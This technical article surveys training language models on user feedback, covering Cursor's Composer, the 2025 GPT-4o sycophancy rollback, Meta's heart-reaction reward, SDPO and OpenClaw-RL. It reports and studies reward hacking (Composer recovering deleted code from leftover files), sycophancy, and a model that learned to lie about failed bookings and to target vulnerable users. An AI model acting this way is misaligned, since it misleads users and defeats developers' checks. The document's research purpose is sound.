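Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use. The model can learn to exploit every part of the system, from the recording of user behaviour to the calculation of the reward. But they argue that hacking is "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users want working code and will object if they don't get it.

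Cursor's own two examples give this argument little support. Users surely noticed when Composer's tool calls failed, but the team was discarding the examples with failed calls, so complaints about them could not affect the training. Cursor found the needless questions by tracking how often the agent made edits. Users usually just answer a question that sounds reasonable, so there is no complaint to include in the reward.

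Developers can also monitor what a model does in simulated tasks, which gives them a check beyond the score. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor created practice tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to write it again. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model sometimes recovered the answer instead. In one task, it found a leftover file from a program that checks Python code, worked out the file's format and read a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs run, to reconstruct a library's interface. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring agents.

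The company's argument is stronger for these simulated hacks than for its own two examples. On a real project, reading a leftover file to find a function's signature may be good work, because the programmer wants the function and doesn't care whether the model reinvents it. Reading the file counts as cheating only because the developer staged the task. Real requests aren't staged, so training on them removes the shortcuts that depend on staging.

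Retraining on what users accept doesn't remove the gap between what users want and what the reward records. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but whether the reward does capture what users want is disputed. Programmers can also react only to what they notice, so an edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the codebase for years and count as a success. In chat products, users have rewarded flattery, a failure that complaints don't reveal because people enjoy it.

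Real users can therefore help expose a hack when it annoys them and the developer records their annoyance in a measure that the model isn't trained to raise. But they have to put up with the hack until it is fixed. Cursor treats each attempted hack as a bug report, but by then the bug has already reached customers, and the company hasn't said how long either of the two hacks lasted.

### Later models and longer tasks

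Cursor's announcements since March 2026 contain no new measurements of training on live use. Composer 2.5 does address one weakness of the method: a single reward for a long task doesn't show which step went wrong. For example, an agent may make hundreds of valid tool calls and one call to a tool that doesn't exist. If it gets an error message and still finishes the task, the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

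For such cases the researchers insert a short hint at the faulty step, such as a reminder of which tools are available. With the hint in context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. They then train the same model to match those probabilities at that step without the hint, using the KL divergence between the two distributions as the loss. Unlike a rejection, this self-distillation can supply the right answer. For example, a hint that the function is now called `read_table` would directly raise the probability of that name. Cursor used hints for many habits, including coding style and how the model communicates, but hasn't said that any of the hints came from users' messages.

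The rest of Composer 2.5's training took place in simulation, with 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the model came third on an independent index of coding agents with a score of 63, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65. Independent results like these confirm that Cursor can train a strong coding model, but they can't show how much live updates contribute, because only Cursor has tested the same model with and without them.

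Cursor also uses its records more conventionally, as training data. Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceX's AI division and released in July 2026, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between programmers and agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that an old copy of Cursor's code was accidentally included in the training data. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so the company left the benchmark out of its published results. The same problem could mislead a developer who uses such a test to decide whether a new checkpoint is safe to release, because a model that has seen the code behind the test questions can keep its score while getting worse at other work.

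Longer tasks will make the five-hour cycle difficult to maintain. In March 2026 Composer usually received feedback within an hour of proposing an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before the user looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a move in that direction, with reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours. If a task outlasts a training cycle, the developer will have replaced the checkpoint that began it by the time the user responds. The developer must then either train on data from the old checkpoint or release less often.

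The researchers are also considering versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would keep a correction such as `read_table` from affecting programmers elsewhere. But one organization produces far less feedback than all of Cursor's users together, and the method needs large batches. Cursor promised a new version of Composer in *Grok 4.5 is now available!* in July 2026, but didn't say whether it would be trained this way.

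## User approval as a reward in ChatGPT and at Meta

A chatbot's answer rarely produces a lasting result like an edit that stays in a codebase, so chat companies often collect users' reactions to responses, such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. OpenAI and Meta have both used this approval as a reward. Both new models did well in live tests but also picked up habits their developers didn't want. ChatGPT became sycophantic, tending to flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong.

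### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
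| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded, after two days of monitoring, that the model's behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late that night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Restoring the old weights took longer than changing the system prompt because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

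OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

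A small example shows how harmless changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{approval}}$$

and a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. Flattery wins once $w$ is above 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If two separate changes each have the effect of adding 0.4 to $w$, both pass their own tests, but together they reverse the ranking. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or explained what the primary reward measures, so outsiders can't tell how closely this matches what happened.

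Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested 14 models with and without a description of the user directly before the question, and the description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The weights were the same in both conditions, so stored notes about a user can make a model more sycophantic even if the company never updates its weights.

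Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and users who tried the new model in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

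The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the new reward used. If a model learns to please people at the moment they rate it, a test that counts their ratings will show an improvement.

This was a periodic update, not continuous learning. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, training and testing each version before release. The incident is therefore evidence about approval as a reward, whatever the speed of retraining, though faster retraining would have made the problem harder to contain. With Composer's five-hour cycle, a developer could have released nine more checkpoints during the two days that OpenAI spent monitoring this update.

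OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the A/B results look good, and to testing for sycophancy before deployment.

### Meta's prediction of a heart

Meta described its system in more technical detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The signal is the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add by holding a finger on a response. Only about 0.1% of responses get one.

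The team chose hearts partly because they were associated with people continuing to use the chatbot. When the share of hearts on a person's first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since someone who already enjoys the chatbot is likely both to give hearts and to come back.

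Han and colleagues then trained a reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, to predict the probability that a response would receive a heart, given the response and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They trained it on a million responses, raising the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10% so that it had enough positive examples. The model scored a response that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured change in hearts across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot.

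The reward model predicted users' behavior well but was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Its training data treated every response without a heart as a negative example, although nearly all good answers get no heart. The model therefore learned when people tend to give hearts as well as what they like. People often give them at the end of a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

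In the last step, Llama 3 70B wrote four responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made that response more likely, with a KL penalty to limit how much the model changed. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and the likelihood of a heart reaction, each on its own set of prompts. This is online training with fixed reward models, because the model wrote new responses during training but the users' reactions came from earlier chats. The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, then gave each to a random group of users for at least a million prompts.

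| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million responses to about 1,280. Its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate version is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

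According to the paper's introduction, the 28% rise came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results show that the helpfulness score fell by 16% in that version. This percentage is hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful in the Bradley–Terry model. If these are raw scores from that model, the loss is modest, since a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response in about 56% of comparisons.

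Most of the change was in tone. The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed almost the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also began to say goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!", and it did so again after the next message. People were giving hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, so the model learned to end conversations. Composer's hacks at Cursor had avoided a penalty, whereas this model's goodbyes copied something that merely tended to occur alongside the reward.

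Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. This reading is generous, because the moderate version's rate of goodbyes nearly tripled and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Asking fewer questions may earn a chatbot more heart reactions while giving it less information about what the user needs.

### When a reward amplifies agreement

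Flattery doesn't have to be what most users want for training to increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition exactly. As in the derivation of DPO, the best possible model multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose a user's prompt implies a false belief and the old model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its responses. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree and $m_0$ the average over the others. The change in the rate of agreement is then

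$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. For example, suppose the old model agrees 20% of the time, agreeing responses score half a point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ratio of $m_1$ to $m_0$ is then about 2.7, and the rate of agreement doubles to 40%. If the old model had kept to the facts and agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise the rate to less than 3%.

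The exponential also gives rare, very high scores a large weight. Suppose honest responses all score 0.5, while nine in ten flattering ones score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Honest responses then have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3. If 20% of responses are flattering before training, training slightly reduces that share with a strong KL penalty ($\beta$ = 10) but raises it to 31% with a weak one ($\beta$ = 1), because the few high-scoring flattering responses outweigh all the other flattering ones. A reward that looks safe in an experiment with a strong penalty can therefore fail when a developer weakens the penalty.

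Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favored agreement, and that this predicted which way training would shift the model's behavior. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't remove existing sycophancy, and the developer still has to recognize which prompts contain a false belief.

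Much of a model's sycophancy may already be present before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

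This is good evidence that preference data doesn't cause all sycophancy, but weak evidence about ratings from users. Two of the three model families, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used preference pairs that contrasted a large model's responses with a tiny model's, so the pairs don't record whether anyone felt flattered. The results also fit the formula above, in which a reward for agreement has more effect on a model that already agrees fairly often.

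### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the ChatGPT incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on approval could have much worse results, at least with simulated users. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, which uses single responses marked good or bad, and began the next round with the new weights. This is close to learning during deployment, except that the users were simulated.

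The conversations began from about 128,000 prepared situations of four kinds. Some users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to continue a harmful habit, and others were unsure whether to try something risky. A third group asked about politics in a way that revealed their views. The rest wanted to book a ticket or a table, but the booking software always returned an error that they couldn't see.

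The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds despite its earlier safety training. It encouraged the habits, left out the drawbacks of the risky choices and agreed with even extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

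In these runs, all the users gave approval that a model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with such users making up only 2% of the total. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, but gave everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer reading 100 random chats would expect to find only two with these users. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

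The researchers tried two remedies, and both helped less than they had hoped. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harm only a little, though it improved the model's results on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about its success and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

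The researchers designed these situations so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. The booking system always failed, and risky choices reliably turned out well for the users who asked for advice, neither of which is realistic. The study therefore can't show how common such manipulation would be in a real product. It does show that a common training method can teach a model to identify and exploit a small group of users without anyone intending it.

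### What real people approve of

Later research with real people supports the premise that they often approve of answers that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its responses 9% higher in quality, but they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The final version, published in *Science* in 2026, covers 2,405 participants in three experiments and reaches the same conclusions.

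Ratings from an actual product, Anthropic's Claude, show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations for ones that could leave a person less in control of their own life, for instance by confirming a false belief or making a personal decision for them. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

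The ratings fell well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted on the AI's advice or judgment against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, the ratings stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. User approval can therefore reflect a harm that the user has noticed, but only after it has happened.

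These findings are observational. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Severe cases were also rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

How much people reward agreement also depends on who is judging and in what role. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets. The preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries judged the responses. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

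When users made moral claims that were wrong, the difference was 23.4 points in favor of agreement in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets contain different questions and answers, so who judged the answers may not explain the whole gap. Still, people seem to find flattery easier to resist when it is meant for someone else, and a thumbs-up nearly always comes from the user who received the answer.

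### How approval differs from correction

Users usually correct a model after finding something wrong, but they may approve of its work before anyone has checked it. If a coding assistant writes a tidy script that calls `load_table`, the user may give it a thumbs-up and discover an hour later that it crashes. Some users thank an agent for work that failed, as a later section describes.

Approval also doesn't identify what to change. Like a rejected suggestion in Cursor Tab, a thumbs-down on the script contains no information about `read_table`, and training on it makes even the correct lines less likely.

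The people who give ratings are also unrepresentative. Suppose that 90,000 of 100,000 responses concern work and get a heart 0.05% of the time, while the other 10,000 are personal and get one 0.55% of the time. The overall rate is 0.1%, as at Meta, but the personal chats supply 55 of the 100 hearts, so they influence the reward more than all the work chats do. Sharma and colleagues point out that the mix can also shift over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer to report, and emotional conversations make up more of the ratings.

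A developer could correct for the mix of topics, but not easily for the difference between people who rate and people who don't. Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from single responses, since users almost never rate two answers to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one randomly chosen response from each pair and trained a reward model to predict whether annotators had preferred it. Its accuracy was only 3% lower than with full pairs. This is encouraging, but annotators had judged every response in that data, whereas in Meta's product 99.9% of responses get no heart, for unknown reasons.

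Hostile users can also distort a model through the feedback they give.

### Keeping approval in balance

OpenAI still calls approval a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Meta used hearts because annotators who follow a rulebook may miss what ordinary users care about. The case for keeping approval is that other rewards can counterbalance it, and Meta's moderate version is the best example. It gained nearly 10% more hearts, and on the Bradley–Terry reading, annotators would prefer the baseline in about 52% of comparisons, a barely noticeable loss of helpfulness.

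Tests with Anthropic's models give some support for this as well. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to get it to take over a user's judgment. They then selected the responses that scored highest on a standard preference model, which had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. This selection neither raised nor lowered the rate of bad responses much, whereas users' ratings had favored such responses.

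Balancing user approval against other rewards works only if one of them measures what approval damages. Meta's helpfulness and safety rewards evidently did not penalize needless goodbyes enough to stop them. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then get no heart reward, provided the helpfulness model gave it a low score.

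After the April incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with harms that people later regret, but it would help less if a company measured satisfaction by whether people return, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Meta's heart reactions were also linked to retention, and training on them still produced the goodbyes.

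Developers can also use approval without training on it. Meta could use its reward model to predict, before release, whether users would dislike a new version, which would give that version no incentive to seek hearts. Developers can also use a thumbs-down to find a conversation worth reading, where the user's next message may explain what was wrong.

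## Learning from the user's next message

A user who writes "I said YES or NO only" has rejected the last answer and explained what was wrong with it. WildFeedback summarized such messages and had a model write a new answer, while Jin and colleagues had Llama revise the old one. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), trains the model on the message itself and needs no rewritten answer, reward model or judge.

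A model can often fix its mistake once the user's complaint is in its context. SDPO compares the model with and without the complaint, then trains it to behave from the start as it would have with the complaint.

### Scoring the same response twice

Each training example consists of the conversation so far ($x$), the model's response ($y$) and the user's next message ($o$). A conversation in which the user replies to four responses therefore gives four examples.

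The model writes $y$ as usual, and the software records the probability of each token. Once the user has replied, the software builds another prompt by adding $o$ to the original request, with a note that this is a future message to use as a guide. The model writes nothing new at this point. It processes its old response again after the new prompt and computes a new probability for every token. The advantage of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

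$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the token at position $i$ without the user's message, and $q_i$ is its probability with the message. The advantage is positive if the message makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains. Suppose the comma had a probability of 0.50 without the complaint and 0.05 with it. Its advantage is $\log(0.05/0.50)\approx-2.30$, so training makes the comma less likely. Suppose the complaint also raises the probability of starting with "YES" from 0.30 to 0.90. That token's advantage is $\log(0.90/0.30)\approx+1.10$, so training makes it more likely. Training on a thumbs-down would have made both tokens less likely, even though "YES"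 was what the user wanted.

The update uses the policy gradient, as Cursor's does, but with a separate advantage for every token instead of one reward for a whole suggestion. It can also be written as a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before token $i$. The bar means that training treats the probabilities computed with the user's message as a fixed target, so the model without the message moves towards the model with it. The loss compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, while the advantage uses only the token in the response. Both give the same update on average, and the researchers used the advantage because it is simpler.

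Both versions also weight each token by how often the model would write it, which matters for new facts. Suppose the model gives `load` a probability of 0.90 and `read` 0.02 where the function name begins, and the user's correction changes these to 0.05 and 0.90. The advantages are −2.89 and +3.81, but they become −2.60 and +0.08 when multiplied by the model's original probabilities. The early updates therefore mainly discourage `load_table`, and the push towards `read_table` stays weak until the model writes that name more often.

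Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the advantages for 24 exchanges to see the effect of such messages. When a user asked for 27 times 4 after the model had drafted an email, the advantages were close to zero throughout the draft. When a user instead asked for a more formal version, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative advantages. Some unrelated messages slightly raised the probability of tokens that the model had been unsure about, as if a change of subject meant that the answer had been acceptable.

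The method does not separate helpful corrections from harmful ones. If a user pushes for an answer the model should have refused, and the complaint makes that answer more likely, training reinforces it. Jin and colleagues instructed the model to follow safety guidelines when revising answers, even if the user suggested otherwise. SDPO's prompt has no such instruction, though Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that developers could add principles to it.

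### The claim about hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that SDPO indirectly maximizes the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user values a response. Their argument needs two assumptions. One is that users tend to choose the next message that is worth most to them:

$$p(o\mid x,y) = \frac{p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}}{Z(x,y)}$$

Here $p(o\mid x)$ is how common a message is in general, $r(x,y,o)$ is its value to the user after response $y$, and $Z(x,y)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The other assumption is that the model uses the message exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, by raising the probability of responses that would have made this message likely. Averaged over the messages that the user might send, the advantage of a whole response is then

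$$\mathbb{E}_o[A] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $A$ compares the probability of the whole response with and without the message, as $A_i$ does for one token, and $r(x,y)$ is the average value of those messages. The researchers call this picture of users and models highly stylized, and they note that language models don't literally apply Bayes' rule.

Even if both assumptions hold, a better response doesn't necessarily have a higher average advantage. In the derivation of DPO, the extra term depended only on the prompt, so it cancelled when comparing two responses. Here $Z$ depends on the response too, so it doesn't cancel. Suppose every possible message is worth 1 to the user after response A and 5 after response B. The user would much rather have B, but $\log Z$ is 1 for A and 5 for B, so both responses have an average advantage of zero. Under these assumptions, the average advantage measures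 how much a response changes what the user writes next, rather than how good the response is, so the case for SDPO rests on its experiments.

### Training on conversations with other models

To test SDPO on real users, the researchers took the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that contain a follow-up message. They extracted about 50,000 interactions, each with at most the last five messages as context. They trained four models: Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B, and two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one saved after supervised fine-tuning and the other after preference training with DPO.

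The users were talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so each trained model learned from complaints about another model's answers, and no user saw the trained models' answers. The training was both offline and off-policy. Correcting for the mismatch would require the GPT models' token probabilities, which the logs don't include, so the researchers accepted a biased update.

The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, such as formatting instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

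| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

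All four models improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval. Qwen3-4B had by far the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but also the only clear decline, in maths and coding. Most of the gains for Olmo 3 were below one point, and the paper gives no margins of error. The researchers suspect that smaller or less well-trained models are worse at interpreting the follow-ups, but this doesn't explain why the smallest model gained most on AlpacaEval.

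Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged GPT responses lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9 and its IFEval score to 73.2, so copying GPT's answers doesn't explain the models' improvement. The models could also improve without carefully selected feedback. With 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B kept a little over half of its gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval, though its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A useful further test would have been to pair each response with a follow-up from a different conversation. If the scores had still risen, the content of the users' messages could not have been the cause.

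A later experiment by another team had the opposite result. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* applied SDPO to 15,000 interactions from WildFB, another dataset drawn from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5 to 41.8, its IFEval score from 82.6 to 79.8 and its MMLU-Pro score from 62.3 to 60.5. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Ministral 3 family also got worse on every test. The two experiments used different data, and the later one trained a LoRA adapter. Its researchers were also comparing SDPO with their own method, so they had less reason to optimize it. Still, the original gains seem to depend on details that nobody has identified.

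### Adapting to one simulated user

In another set of experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues did train the model on reactions to its own responses, but another language model, Qwen3-8B, played the user. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B, summarized texts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B also judged the results. It chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200.

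The model updated once every 16 interactions and had changed its style after about three updates, or roughly 50 interactions. Guo and colleagues' online preference training used far more data, 256,000 examples. Style is probably one of the easiest things to learn this way, because a complaint about tone changes the probabilities of many tokens at once.

SDPO also did at least as well as the original model with a description of the user in its prompt. This is a rare direct comparison between changing the weights and using the policy layer, but the description was only a few lines long. A prompt with examples of summaries the user had liked might have done better.

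After 250 interactions, the researchers reversed the user's taste to detailed and professional writing, and the model soon adapted. In a longer experiment, Qwen3-8B answered more varied requests from a user who disliked emojis, filler praise and heavy formatting. The researchers introduced one of these preferences every 500 interactions, for a total of 1,500. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the user and the judge, because smaller models had proved too unreliable. The model kept to the earlier preferences as it learned new ones. But the three preferences are easy to satisfy together, and 1,500 interactions may be too few to show whether the model gradually loses them.

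These simulated users were also much more helpful than real ones, because they were instructed to comment on their preferences after every response and to give no other feedback. Only about a quarter of user messages in WildChat contain feedback. The judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so a summary that became friendlier but less accurate would still have won.

Personal training also requires a separate set of weights for each user, such as a LoRA adapter.

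### OpenClaw-RL and training during use

SDPO describes how to compute an update but not how to run one while people are using the model. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this and tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that carries out tasks on the user's own computer. The system learns from whatever happens after the agent acts, such as the user's reply, an error message or a program's output.

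The system's four parts run without waiting for each other. The agent works on the user's computer and sends its requests to a server that runs the model. A judge evaluates earlier responses while the model answers new requests, and a trainer updates the weights. The system loads the new weights into the running model at set points, so users don't wait for training. In the experiments with personal agents, the system used eight graphics processors, which several users can share.

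The judge is a language model that compares each response with the next event and votes +1, −1 or 0. Thanks, a new topic or a successful tool result counts as +1. An error or a request to redo or change something counts as −1, and anything unclear counts as 0. These rules can penalize good responses. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the judge has to vote −1 on the first recipe, even though it answered the original request well.

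The judge also checks whether the event contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge turns it into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "The library now calls this function `read_table`." The system then applies self-distillation with this hint in the prompt, much as Cursor did for Composer 2.5, whereas SDPO uses the user's raw message. Each response can therefore contribute to two losses:

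$$\mathcal{L}_i = w_{\text{vote}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{vote}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}}$$

Both weights are 1 by default. The vote applies equally to the whole response and is available for nearly every turn. The hint can affect each token differently, but many events don't contain one. For example, a user who writes "thanks, looks good" provides a vote but no hint.

A poor hint can make training unstable by pulling the model towards text it would never write. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the system chooses the one that changes the model's four most likely tokens least across the response. It also limits each change in log-probability to 1 in either direction. In the example about wet water, the comma's −2.30 would count as −1 and the +1.10 for "YES" as +1. In a separate test with a model that used tools, responses kept growing longer. Without such a cap,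 half of them hit the length limit by the end of training, compared with a fifth with it.

These safeguards make it harder to teach the model something new. The hint loss adjusts only the four tokens to which the model already assigns the highest probability at each position. If `read` isn't one of them, the hint can lower the probability of `load` but can't directly raise the probability of `read`.

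### Ten sessions or fifteen

Wang and colleagues simulated three people using OpenClaw for school mathematics. A student wanted explanations without the bold text and numbered lists typical of AI, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Qwen3-32B simulated all three, and the agent used Qwen3-4B. The opening message of each session did not mention the person's preference. The agent passed once its first response met the preference in three sessions in a row. The table shows the average number of sessions this took over five runs. Cognee, like Mem0, is a memory system.

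| Method | One model for all three people | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Votes and hints together worked better than either alone. The paper claims that the method learns faster than memory, but this is true only for the shared model. With separate models, the averages were practically equal, and for the student, Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions while training needed 19.2. Memory also needs no training hardware, though it makes the prompt longer.

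The researchers suggest that the shared model did better because the three preferences are related. It also received data from three people at once, so it had probably been updated more times by the time each person had finished ten sessions. The experiment doesn't show what happens when people who share a model want opposite things.

The benefit of hints depended on how they were chosen and used. When Qwen3-32B was the agent, training took about 12.5 sessions with selected hints, 16.1 with random hints and 15.8 with votes only. The shared 4-billion-parameter model needed 31.0 sessions instead of 10.3 when training compared only the token the agent had written, rather than its four most likely tokens. SDPO also used only the written token in its experiments and still adapted quickly, so how much this choice matters may depend on the setup.

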